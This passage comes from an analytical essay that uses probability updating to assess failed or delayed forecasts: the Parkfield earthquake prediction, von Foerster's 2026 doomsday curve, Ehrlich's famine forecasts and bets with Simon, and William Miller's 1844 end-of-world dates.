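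| Hypothesis | Chance of eight quiet years | Credence, 1985 | Credence, 1993 | Earthquake within five years, seen from 1985 | Seen from 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted line without 1934 | 0.03 | 33% | 3% | 83% | 84% |
| Bell curve from all five intervals | 0.38 | 33% | 34% | 40% | 66% |
| Memoryless, one per 22 years | 0.69 | 33% | 63% | 20% | 20% |
| All three, weighted by credence | – | – | – | 48% | 38% |

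Credence in the fitted line drops to less than a tenth of what it was, while the chance of an earthquake in the next five years falls by only ten percentage points. The chance falls so little because the other hypotheses also put an earthquake at Parkfield within a few decades, and under the bell curve the hazard had been rising throughout the wait. The size of the fall depends on which rival hypotheses are included. Without the middle hypothesis, an observer who began with equal credence in the other two would lower their estimate from 52% to 23%, which is a larger fall but still far smaller than the loss of confidence in the model.

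### The chance that the model was wrong

In 1992, with the window about to close, the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which had endorsed the forecast, asked a working group to review it. NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993) put the chance of the expected earthquake at about 10% a year. Several statistical models gave roughly this figure, and all of them accounted for the earthquake not having happened yet. It was the highest figure anyone had proposed for a specific place, but the working group warned that it was too low to count on an earthquake within a few years.

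The group also judged the 1985 model too simple, mainly because of evidence other than the missed deadline. Surveyors' measurements had shown that the ground moved by detectably different amounts in the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes, although the model assumed that every characteristic earthquake released the same stress. Researchers searching old records had also found ten previously unrecognised earthquakes above magnitude 5.5 within 100 kilometres of Parkfield, which raised doubts about whether all the early shocks belonged to one series. Scientists could have discovered either fact before the deadline and lowered their confidence accordingly.

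The group later wrote that the forecast should have included an estimate of the chance that its assumptions were correct. The forecast left out model uncertainty, the chance that the theory behind a forecast is wrong. The ± 5.2 years measured only how far the scatter of the five dates could shift a straight line fitted to them, and didn't account for the possibility that a straight line was the wrong model.

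If m is the chance that the model is wrong, the survival probability for the whole forecast is

S(t) = (1 − m) × S_model(t) + m × S_rival(t)

Suppose Bakun and Lindh had given their model a 70% chance of being right and used the memoryless process as the alternative. The probability of eight years without the earthquake would then have been 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.23, and they would have forecast a 77% chance of an earthquake before 1993. About nine tenths of that 0.23 comes from the second term, which covers the case where the model is wrong. When a theory makes failure very improbable, almost all of the chance that the forecast fails comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so refining the error range within the theory makes little difference. Giving the model a little over an even chance of being right produces roughly the 67% in the note.

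The dated forecast failed, and the group's own account of what was wrong with it seems to confirm this. But the group called it a "misconception" that the experiment had "failed", which is fair, because the experiment was largely an attempt to record an earthquake with nearby instruments. Stopping it would have saved about $600,000 a year, and the case for continuing required only that a moderate earthquake was more likely at Parkfield than anywhere else.

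A much shorter forecast had failed a few weeks before the deadline. In October 1992 a shock of about magnitude 4.7 near the expected starting point set off the first top-level alert, which meant a 37% chance of the main earthquake within 72 hours. The earthquake did not occur. This single miss is weak evidence against the forecast, which implied a 63% chance of no earthquake. Even a forecast that ruled out an earthquake would have made that outcome only 1.6 times as likely. The working group still worried that the public would remember a false alarm, because the highest alert level meant a probability well below one half. It also objected that a figure as exact as 37% implied an accuracy that nobody had.

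### The earthquake of 2004

On 28 September 2004 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake ruptured the Parkfield section of the fault, more than 38 years after the previous one. At a constant 10% a year from the start of 1993, the chance of no earthquake before that date was about 29%, so the estimate in the 1993 review was reasonably consistent with this outcome.

*Comparison with the forecast*, by CISN, the state and federal network that monitors California's earthquakes, reports that the 2004 earthquake was about the size predicted in 1985 and, as predicted, broke the same section of the fault as its predecessors. But it began at the southeastern end and ran northwest, whereas the earthquakes of 1922, 1934 and 1966 ran the other way. No foreshock preceded it, and CISN wrote that the timing "clearly failed". NASA Earth Observatory was more generous, and wrote that although the earthquake came over a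 decade late, its magnitude and behaviour "fulfilled the prediction".

Under the updating rule, the earthquake came too late to rescue the forecast. By the day before it struck, the quiet since 1985 had a probability of about 0.001 under the fitted line and 0.41 under the memoryless process, so the evidence favoured the memoryless process by almost 400 to 1. The hazard by then was about 17% a year under the model and under 5% under the memoryless process, which made the earthquake itself about four times as probable under the model. Together, the delay and the earthquake still favoured the memoryless process by about 100 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 in January 1993. These figures depend on the far tail of a curve fitted to five points, so they are rough. But a late event can outweigh the evidence from the delay only if the forecast had made that much delay fairly likely, and Bakun and Lindh's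 model ruled out late earthquakes altogether.

Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that the 2004 earthquake does not vindicate the prediction. It came late and differed in character from the one Bakun and Lindh had described, and a simple null hypothesis would have led people to expect something like it anyway. If earthquakes struck at random, on average once every 22 years, the chance of at least one between the start of 1985 and September 2004 was 59%. They add that the prediction was too vague in several respects to count as an earthquake prediction, so a random earthquake had a fair chance of fitting its general description. Savage had made a similar point in 1993, writing that even if the earthquake came soon, hypotheses that did not need to exclude the 1934 earthquake would explain it better.

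Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, stress that for the first time a large earthquake had struck in the middle of a dense network built to record it. They do not claim that the date was a success, and they conclude from the lack of obvious precursors that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable". Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that according to Bakun and colleagues the timing of Parkfield's magnitude 6 earthquakes may not be random. Jackson and Kagan reply that the regularity could come from deciding beforehand which magnitudes belong in the series. If researchers select similar shocks and ignore the rest, they can make an irregular record look regular.

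Jackson and Kagan are right on the narrow question, because the forecast gave a time and the time was wrong. But the belief that Parkfield was the best place to put the instruments was also a forecast, and it succeeded. That success isn't evidence against the memoryless model, which assumes the same average rate of earthquakes at the same place. It is some evidence against the view that Parkfield was no likelier than other stretches of the fault to produce a magnitude 6 earthquake.

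Some scientists tried to explain the delay with an additional assumption, that a large earthquake at Coalinga, 40 kilometres away, had affected Parkfield's timing. It struck in May 1983, and Bakun and Lindh had noted in 1985 that its effect on the timing was unknown. Later calculations suggested that it had relieved some of the stress and postponed the next Parkfield earthquake by up to a few years. This explanation is reasonable because the size of the effect can be calculated, but the effect is too small to account for the whole delay. Harris and Arrowsmith describe several studies which found that, long before 2004, the fault had regained all the strain it lost in 1966. They also consider the opposite model, in which a longer wait produces a larger earthquake, but that model would have required much more slip than the fault produced in 2004.

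The monitoring network makes the bolder claim that the 2004 earthquake "was not late according to current models". Those models measure irregularity as the standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes divided by their mean. For the seven known earthquakes, the network gives a value of 0.44, in the middle of the range for typical faults. But the seven include the 2004 earthquake, and its lateness raised the ratio, which makes the delay look less unusual. The five earlier intervals alone have a ratio of 0.33, and a bell curve fitted to them gives only about a 1% chance of a wait as long as 38 years. The chance rises to about 5% after allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the true mean and spread from only five intervals. It is reasonable to conclude from the 2004 earthquake that Parkfield is less regular than people thought, but not that nobody should have been surprised by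 the delay.

Jackson and Kagan also worry about how the characteristic earthquake model has since been used. Official hazard calculations still rely on versions of it, now with uncertain parameters and interactions between neighbouring fault sections, and they point out that each added parameter makes the model harder to falsify. *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 -- 2011, R.I.P* (2012) tested a different implication, that magnitude 6 shocks should be unusually common at Parkfield compared with smaller ones. The earthquakes recorded there from 1967 to 2005 showed no such surplus, and their sizes fitted the ordinary pattern, in which earthquakes become steadily rarer as magnitude increases. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on timing, but a period with only one magnitude 6 earthquake provides limited evidence.

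### Whether an overdue earthquake is nearer

A longer quiet period can mean a longer wait still to come, although many people called Parkfield overdue after 1993, as if the earthquake must be getting closer. In a 1989 paper, Davis, Jackson and Kagan found that this happens when waiting times follow the lognormal, a common distribution. Sornette and Knopoff worked out the general rule in *The Paradox of the expected Time until the Next Earthquake* (1997).

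If t years have passed since the last earthquake, the expected further wait is the area under the survival curve beyond t, divided by the height of the curve at t:

expected further wait = ∫ₜ^∞ S(u) du / S(t)

As the quiet period t grows, the expected remaining wait shortens if the probability of long intervals falls faster than under an exponential distribution, and lengthens if it falls more slowly. Under the exponential itself, which has a constant hazard, the expected wait stays the same. The table gives the expected wait for five distributions, all with an average interval of 22 years.

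| How the intervals vary | Expected further wait just after an earthquake | After 11 quiet years | After 22 | After 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly 22 years | 22 | 11 | 0 | – |
| Equally likely to be anything up to 44 years | 22 | 16.5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Exponential (constant hazard) | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Lognormal, standard deviation equal to the mean | 22 | 19 | 21 | 24 |
| Power law, S(t) = (1 + t/44)⁻³ | 22 | 27.5 | 33 | 38.5 |

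A lognormal distribution is a bell curve for the logarithm of the interval, so it allows for some very long waits. In the lognormal row, the expected wait falls for the first decade or so and then starts to rise. It falls at first because each passing year brings the end of a typical interval closer. Once a typical interval has passed, continued quiet is mostly a sign that this interval is one of the unusually long ones.

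Whether an "overdue" earthquake is nearer or further off depends on the tail of the distribution of intervals between earthquakes, which nobody can determine from a short record. Sornette and Knopoff note that adding a cutoff, or longest possible interval, to a distribution can reverse the answer, and that the next observation may always exceed a supposed cutoff. At Parkfield, the longest recorded interval was 32 years until one of 38 years followed. *Updating seismic hazard at Parkfield* fitted five distributions to the sequence and calculated a yearly probability of the next earthquake from each, but the sequence has far too few intervals to choose between their tails.

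Even in a memoryless process, the expected wait is constant only for someone who already knows the average interval. Someone who estimates the average from past earthquakes must also count the current quiet spell, which gets longer every year. With Sornette and Knopoff's formula, each quiet year at Parkfield after 1966 added two months to the estimated average. The same effect occurs in Sevilla and Erdil's version of Laplace's rule, where a long quiet spell is evidence of a low hazard.

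Seismologists have tested the idea of overdue earthquakes on a much larger scale. According to the seismic gap hypothesis, the hazard on a fault or plate boundary rises with the time since its last large earthquake. In 1979 McCann and colleagues used it to map zones of high, medium and low earthquake potential around the rim of the Pacific. Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, compared the map with the more than 40 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above that struck in the next ten years. They rejected the hypothesis with high confidence, because the hazard was higher than usual in places with recent earthquakes and the stretches that had been quiet for decades mostly stayed quiet.

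Defenders refined the forecast, but *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024), a review of the debate, reports that the earthquakes after 1989 did not support the refined version either. It says that many seismologists overlooked these results or blamed them on how one researcher had applied the theory. The review concludes that nobody has proposed a new testable version since the mid-1990s.

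Kagan and Jackson point out that plate motion fixes only the long-term average rate of slip, so a fault can still slip in clusters. The build-up of strain is therefore not enough to support the hypothesis. But a test on broad zones around an ocean does not show that the hazard falls with time on every fault. An earthquake can relieve stress on the section that broke while adding stress to neighbouring sections, and in a test of large zones the neighbours' earthquakes would count as clustering. Northwestern University's *forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023) describes a model that allows for both patterns. It uses the order and timing of all known past earthquakes, where older models used only the average interval and the time since the last one, so it can produce clusters with long gaps between them.

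### Forecasts still open in 2026

Official forecasts for the San Francisco Bay Area assume that the hazard rises as time passes without a major earthquake. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gave a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more before 2043. In September 2026 the agency raised its figure for the next 30 years to 74.1%. Quarnstrom (2026), in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*, reports that USGS recalculated the figure at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle*, and that the San Andreas fault's share of the risk rose most, from 21.9% to 25.5%. ABC News' *Odds of major earthquake striking San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) attributes the increase to the time that had passed without a major earthquake, which had allowed stress to build up. The seismologist Lucy Jones told ABC News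 that the San Andreas "could go another hundred years, it could be tomorrow".

Raising a forecast because the earthquake has not happened breaks no rule of probability. The new forecast covers a later 30-year window. The chance of an earthquake by the original deadline has fallen from 72% to a little over half because fewer years remain. The hazard has risen from about 4.2% to 4.4% a year, if each 30-year probability is spread evenly over its window. A model in which stress accumulates implies a rise of that kind.

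The quiet years should also have counted slightly against the model itself. Under the 2014 forecast, the chance of no such earthquake by September 2026 was nearly 60%. A rival forecast based on half the hazard would have put that chance at about 76%, so the evidence favours the rival by 1.3 to 1. This supports only a very small downward adjustment, but the published explanations for the new figure mention only the upward one. If USGS keeps moving the window forward and the earthquake still doesn't happen, the downward adjustments will accumulate, and a reader who looks only at the latest 30-year figure won't see them. The fair test is to keep the old forecast, with its deadline of 2043, alongside the new one.

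By 2018 California had gone 100 years without a major earthquake on any of its three best-known faults. Mary Caperton Morton describes a study of traces in the ground that found no comparable gap in the past 1,000 years. One response is that stress must now be unusually high. Jackson had suggested in 2014 that geologists might instead have counted too many past earthquakes, which would make the base rate too high and the gap much less remarkable than it looked. Both explanations fit the gap equally well, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a review of how geologists identify old earthquakes.

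By September 2026, 22 years had passed since the last Parkfield earthquake, equal to the average interval on which Bakun and Lindh based their forecast. *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake* (Hearn, 2026) describes an internal USGS meeting in March 2026 and the resulting plans to prepare for the next earthquake, which include a detailed laser survey of the ground surface and better seismometers towards the southern end of the section. The summary of the plans gives past intervals of 12 to 38 years but no date for the next earthquake. A bell curve fitted to all six intervals would give about a 35% chance of an earthquake in the five years from September 2026, and a constant hazard would give about 18%.

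## Population catastrophe: the doomsday date of 2026 and Ehrlich's famines

Observers can check a population forecast against new figures every year, whereas the seismologists waiting at Parkfield could mainly check whether the earthquake had come. Each figure is an interim sign, which is an observation, made before the deadline, that the forecast's theory makes more or less likely. Enough signs that conflict with the theory can refute a forecast decades before its deadline.

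*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), published in *Science*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve went to infinity late in 2026, and the paper's full title gave the date as Friday, 13 November. All three authors worked in an electrical engineering department. Von Foerster, a physicist, was also a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

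### A curve that reaches infinity

A population in exponential growth increases by the same percentage every year. Biologists often assume that the percentage falls as a population becomes crowded and its members compete for food, so that numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed that people are different, because they communicate and cooperate. More people can build a stronger coalition against hunger and disease, so the growth rate a should rise with the population N:

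a = a₀ N^(1/k)

If τ is the time left until doomsday, this leads to

N = K / τ^k

The best fit put doomsday at 2026.87 ± 5.50, with K = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990. Since k is almost 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. Halving the time left doubles the population, so each doubling takes half of the time that remains. From November 1960 that meant about 33 years, and from the start of 2016 about five and a half. (The paper prints the doubling time as 0.445τ, but its own formula gives 0.50τ. The figure of 30 years for 1960 in Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, probably comes from the misprint.)

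The typical gap between the curve and the 24 population estimates was only 7%. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" reports that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 30 years. It also notes that its extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last data point, but this is 4% of the time since the birth of Christ. Over that period, the projected population rose from about three billion to infinity. The ± 5.50 years, like the error range at Parkfield, left out the chance that this was the wrong kind of curve. The paper notes that the equation, run backwards, puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, which is far longer than the age of the universe.

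### Which part was a joke

The exact day, November 13, 2026, was a joke. *The New York Times* explained in 1960 that von Foerster had looked near the middle of his range for a suitable date and found a Friday the thirteenth, according to a *Science* report reproduced in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). It was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the science did not support such a precise date. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but the error range runs from May 2021 to May 2032.

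Von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he was using the equation to draw attention to the trouble accelerating growth would bring. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, but meant to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. In public, von Foerster treated the paper as serious. The historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found in his papers that he once wrote a withering reply to a critical letter, then hurriedly revised it when the editors told him the letter was itself a joke.

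The paper's subtitle also contained a condition. Population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia. On that reading, the authors had only worked out what a trend implied, and the population in 2026 cannot prove them wrong because the trend did not continue. They seem to have taken this view themselves, since they titled their 1962 reply to critics "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists among the follow-up papers in *Papers on World Population*.

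Because the date was conditional, missing it would not refute the forecast, but the theory behind it can still be tested. Von Foerster and colleagues explained the trend by proposing that larger human populations cooperate better and therefore grow faster. If they were right, the growth rate should have kept rising after 1960.

### When the curve failed

The table compares the curve with United Nations mid-year estimates, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The curve's growth rate is k/τ.

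| Year | Population on the curve | UN estimate | Growth rate on the curve | UN growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 billion | 4.07 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1987 | 4.72 billion | 5.05 billion | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 billion | 6.17 billion | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| 2015 | 16.1 billion | 7.47 billion | 8.7% | 1.2% |

The real population was larger than the curve predicted for more than three decades, then fell below it at the end of 1993. This agrees with MacEachern's remark to Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, halfway to doomsday. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn joked that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, but the curve stayed within about 11% of the UN estimates until 1999.

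The departure from the curve was visible much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.28% in 1963 and fell below the curve's rate in 1974. The total stayed above the curve for longer because growth in the 1960s had run well above the curve's rate, building up a lead that took 20 years to use up. Umpleby's 1987 paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" was right about the total, but by then growth was 1.8% a year, and keeping up with the curve required 2.5%.

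The forecast had plainly failed by about 1995 on the growth rate, three decades before its doomsday date, and by 2010 at the latest on the population total. In 1995 the growth rate was 1.4%, less than half the 3.2% on the forecast's curve. Moving doomsday to the latest date in the error range lowers the required rate only to 2.7%. By 2003 the curve's population total was more than 21% too high, which is three times its typical error on the original data. Even with the latest doomsday date and the other constants unchanged, the total was 20% too high in 2010 and 46% too high in 2015. These figures rely on the UN's current estimates, and an observer in 1995 would have had slightly different ones.

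The growth rate was the better sign because the theory was about growth rates, and because a rate responds at once when behaviour changes, whereas total population also reflects past growth. It therefore helps to ask, before a forecast's deadline arrives, which measurable quantity would depart from the prediction first if the theory were false.

Read literally, the error range of ± 5.50 years allows for doomsday as late as May 2032, and perhaps later, since the paper gave no confidence level for the range. But a curve that reached infinity in May 2032 would put the population in December 2026 at about 33 billion, and the actual figure is about 8.3 billion. Demographers objected in the 1960s that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, and the original curve required faster doubling than that after May 2025. No human population could have followed the curve to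 the end, so the forecast could only be tested by comparing the population with the curve before doomsday.

A supporter could still choose new constants for the equation. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of it, shows that a doomsday around 2100 with k = 1.17 fits the population record reasonably well. But that version implies growth of about 1.6% a year in 2026, nearly double the UN's 0.83%, and the gap is widening. Like the first version, it has already failed on growth rates, even though it fits the population totals.

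Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but unfair to the paper, which ended with a call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate has roughly halved since 1960. A woman in Nova Scotia described a more likely mechanism in a letter to von Foerster that month, which MacEachern found in the archive. Pregnant again in middle age, with two teenage daughters, she wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, the problem "would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

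Population trends since 1960 have refuted the theory that growth accelerates as population rises, but much of the warning still stands. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted on Slashdot, concludes that extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances is dangerous. One of the paper's extrapolations has held so far, though. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote "with considerable confidence" that technology would feed the growing population for at least three more generations, and that the pessimists who expected starvation were wrong.

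### Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist and the best known of those pessimists, published his forecast eight years later. His bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) began by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. In the 1970s, he wrote, hundreds of millions of people would starve to death "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He added that it was too late to prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate.

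These claims had a deadline, a size and almost no hedging, and they failed. Famines in the 1970s killed an estimated few million people, many of them in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia. That is a few per cent of the lowest number that "hundreds of millions" could mean. The world death rate fell, and world population grew by about 750 million over the decade. If a reader takes Ehrlich's language to mean a 95% chance of famine on that scale, and a rival forecaster gave it 5%, the outcome favours the rival by 19 to 1. The rival's 5% would have been reasonable, because the deadliest famine on record, in China from 1959 to 1961, killed tens of millions, and for Ehrlich's forecast to come true, several famines of that size had to occur within ten years.

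Baen's *How Long to Doomsday?* quotes an article in which the science writer Isaac Asimov expected society to have "utterly collapsed" by 2000 or sooner, with as many as three billion deaths. Ehrlich and Asimov both reasoned that population growth would lead to shortages and then collapse, so their failed forecasts are not independent.

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich also argued, without giving a date, that growth on a finite planet has to stop, either because fewer people are born or because more people die. That arithmetic is hard to dispute, and a decade without mass famine has no bearing on it. But he feared that deaths would stop growth, and the evidence since 1968 does count against that fear, because falling birth rates have slowed growth. The United Nations' *UN projects world population to peak within this century* (2024) reports a projected peak of around 10.3 billion in the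 mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. A collapse before then would still vindicate the fear, but the longer falling births keep slowing growth, the less reason there is for it.

One reply from Ehrlich's defenders is that new crops prevented the famines he predicted for the 1970s. Plant breeders had developed high-yielding wheat and rice, and farmers in Asia were adopting them as his book came out. The agronomist Norman Borlaug, who won the 1970 Nobel Peace Prize for his part in this "green revolution", called it only "a temporary success" in his address, which *Demography and Policy* quotes. Borlaug's caution supports Ehrlich's undated claim but not his dated one, because Ehrlich had said that the famines would come whatever anyone did. New crops could excuse a forecast that made an exception for them, but Ehrlich had ruled that exception out, so they only explain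 which of his assumptions was wrong.

The other reply is that the warnings changed the outcome, as programmers later said of their repairs before the year 2000. Alarm about population did help family planning programmes get funding, and it may have caused some of the decline in births. Scholars still disagree about how much of that decline came from the programmes and how much from education, incomes and the fall in infant deaths. But slower population growth cannot explain why the hundreds of millions of deaths forecast for the 1970s did not occur. The growth rate had peaked in 1963, five years before Ehrlich's book. If it had stayed at its 1970 level, the world would have had about 80 million more people in 1980, or 2% more, most of them small children.

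The reply that births slowed is much stronger over a longer period. Growth at the 1970 rate until 2026 would have produced about 11.5 billion people, over three billion more than there are, and nobody knows how well the world would have fed them. The slowdown does little to excuse the failed forecast of famines in the 1970s, but it is a fairly good reason not to treat the fact that most people now have enough to eat as proof that unchecked growth would have been harmless.

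### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon believed that human ingenuity would keep making resources more plentiful, and in 1980 he and Ehrlich agreed to bet on it. Ehrlich, advised by John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The two sides took $200 worth of each at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. By 1990 all five metals had become cheaper in real terms. The bundle had lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

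In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) observe that many people came to treat the outcome of the bet as proof that scarcity was not a problem. They repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007, each time buying equal dollar amounts of the same five metals and adjusting for inflation.

| Length of bet | Number of periods | Share won by Ehrlich | Ehrlich's average return |
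|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 98 | 61.2% | 10.5% |
| 25 years | 83 | 59.0% | 13.8% |

Simon happened to choose one of the 15 worst decades for Ehrlich's side. The paper concludes that he won more by luck than by skill, and that the bet is no argument against conserving resources.

They are right that the bet proves little, but their own result is also weaker than it looks. Periods that start a year apart share nine years, so the 98 bets are far from independent. The series contains only ten complete decades that don't overlap, and a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time. Simon did better in two earlier studies that they cite. McClintick and Emmett examined the twentieth century decade by decade and found that Simon would have won five of the ten bets by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Perry found that he would have won a rematch from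 1990 to 2000.

All these results can be true together. If the price of the bundle rises by half in six decades of a century and halves in the other four, Ehrlich wins 60% of the bets and makes an average of 10% on each, close to what Kiel and colleagues found. Yet the price ends the century 29% lower than it started, because a price that halves must double to recover. The share of ten-year bets won therefore shows who would usually win, but not whether metals are getting scarcer.

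Metal prices also move in swings that can last longer than a decade. Suppose a price swings between one and a half times its trend and two thirds of it over a 30-year cycle, and two people bet at the top of a swing. Ten years later the price will have fallen by 40% if the trend rises 1% a year, and by 51% if it falls 1% a year, so Simon wins either way. The result depends mostly on when in the cycle the bet began, and a longer bet helps only if it covers several cycles.

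Under the updating rule, Simon's win is similarly modest evidence for his theory. If he had a 75% chance of winning a decade under the theory and a 39% chance based on the historical record, the win favours the theory by only about 1.9 to 1. The size of the price fall strengthens the evidence somewhat, since most of the decades Simon would have won were less lopsided. But 1980 came at the end of a decade of high commodity prices, so a large fall was less surprising than the full record suggests.

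The result may reflect Ehrlich's judgement of markets more than resource scarcity, since he chose the metals. *Better lucky than good* (2022), by Emmett and Grabowski, treats the bet as a short sale, in which one party sells an asset it does not own and gains if the price drops. Simon, as the seller, could win at most $1,000, while his possible loss was unlimited. Emmett and Grabowski examined the choice of metals, the amounts and the length of the bet, using what each man could have known in 1980. They found that with a carefully built portfolio Ehrlich should win more often than not. His loss was therefore partly due to investment technique, which further weakens the bet as a test of scarcity, because a forecaster can be right about resources and still pick the wrong five metals, or be wrong about resources and pick well.

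Price is an indirect measure of scarcity. Kiel and colleagues list recessions, political upheaval, cartels and speculation among the things that can move it. An international body had been buying tin to hold up its price, but it ran out of money in 1985, during the decade of the bet, and the price collapsed. The collapse added to Simon's winnings even though there was no more tin in the ground than before.

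### The bet that Simon declined

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends over the ten years from 1994. They expected, among other things, less firewood and fertile cropland per person, declining ocean fisheries, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. Simon refused. The Bet On It blog post *Truth Serum* quotes him explaining that he would gladly bet on athletes' performances at the next Olympics, but his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track.

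Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, calculated that at the ten-year mark Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 items and Simon one, with three measured too poorly to decide. When they extended the test to the latest available figures, the count moved to nine to three. Deaths from AIDS are one reason for the shift, because they rose steeply over the decade of the bet and then fell. An observer scoring the same prediction in 2004 and one scoring it ten years later would have reached opposite results.

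Simon had said he preferred direct measures of human welfare, and he did well on those. Life expectancy at birth was 66.1 years when the proposed bet would have begun in 1994, 68.7 when it would have ended in 2004, and 72.6 by 2018. Fish consumption per person also increased, because fish farming more than made up for the shortfall in fish caught at sea. Of the measures he had suggested, only skin cancer went against him. Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events again largely validated his optimism.

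That verdict depends on letting one side choose the measures. Simon would have lost heavily on the terms Ehrlich and Schneider offered. Yet several of their items were bad tests, because both sides' theories predicted the same result. Cropland per person must fall if population grows faster than farmland, and Simon would have predicted that as readily as Ehrlich. The same goes for firewood, which people stop burning as they get richer.

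Life expectancy is a better measure of what matters but only a moderately good test. It had been rising for decades by 1995, and someone who expected a collapse in 2050 could have expected life expectancy to rise for another ten years. The rise does count heavily against Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of a higher death rate within a few years. It is weak evidence against a pessimist who says that people are living well by running down soil, fisheries and climate, because that theory predicts good years first. Such a pessimist needs to say when the decline will begin, or at least which measurement would show that it is not coming. The 15 trends were an attempt to do this, and the most useful were those, such as the fish catch, where Simon's theory allowed for a substitute and Ehrlich's did not.

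Bet On It argues that a bet has force because both sides have agreed beforehand that the measure counts. Ehrlich and Simon agreed on the terms of the 1980 bet but not on those proposed in 1995, which is a reason to give the 1980 bet more weight as a test of the two men. But although both accepted a ten-year period and five metals, neither choice was good enough to show which of their theories was true.

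## The end of the world on a date: 1844 and 1954

When a deadline passes without the predicted event, a forecaster can save the theory by moving the date or by changing what counts as the event. The followers of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, did both in 1844. Miller had predicted that Christ would return in person, raise the righteous dead and melt the earth with fire, which nobody could have overlooked. In 1954, three psychologists joined a small group near Chicago that expected a flood on 21 December. Their account of how the believers reacted when no flood came became one of the best-known studies in social psychology, but much of it now looks wrong.

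### From a year to a day to heaven

Miller took a "day" in biblical prophecy to mean a year. He explained in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) that he counted three prophetic periods from dates he had found in works of chronology.

| Prophetic period | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 days | 457 BC | 1843 |
| "Seven times", or 2,520 days | 677 BC | 1843 |
| 1,335 days | AD 508 | 1843 |

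Scholars disagreed by a few years about the starting events and Miller chose the earliest dates, which makes the agreement between the three counts less striking. He reached his conclusion in 1818, spent five years looking for objections and began lecturing in 1833. He estimated that the movement gained about 50,000 believers.

At first William Miller said only that the end would come "about the year 1843", if he had made no mistake in his calculation. Some of his colleagues censured him for the "if", which admitted that his model might be wrong but didn't say how likely that was. In December 1842 he committed himself to a window from 21 March 1843 to 21 March 1844, so an ordinary day on 22 March 1844 would prove him wrong. The quiet years since 1818 had not counted against his forecast, because he had put almost none of the probability on them.

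After the window closed, Miller wrote that "many walked no more with us". Others found a reason to expect the end later that year. *Seventh Month Movement*, a church website's history, reports that Apollos Hale, Sylvester Bliss and others corrected a one-year error in the count from BC to AD. There is no year zero, so 2,300 years from 457 BC end in 1844. The correction was sound, but it meant the three periods no longer ended in the same year, since the one that began in AD 508 still ended in 1843.

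Samuel Snow, another preacher in the movement, proposed 22 October 1844. The ancient Hebrews cleansed their sanctuary on the tenth day of the seventh month, which fell on that date by one old Jewish calendar. *Foundations of the Seventh-day Adventist Message and Mission* quotes an argument from the time that Jesus "will certainly come" on that day. If 23 October was an ordinary day, the claim was false. It was riskier than Miller's original prediction because it allowed only one day instead of a year, and it relied on a method that had just failed. Its supporters should have been less confident than before, but according to Miller some of them treated belief in the date as a test of salvation. Miller himself accepted the date two or three weeks beforehand, partly because the idea had spread so widely that he took it for a work of God.

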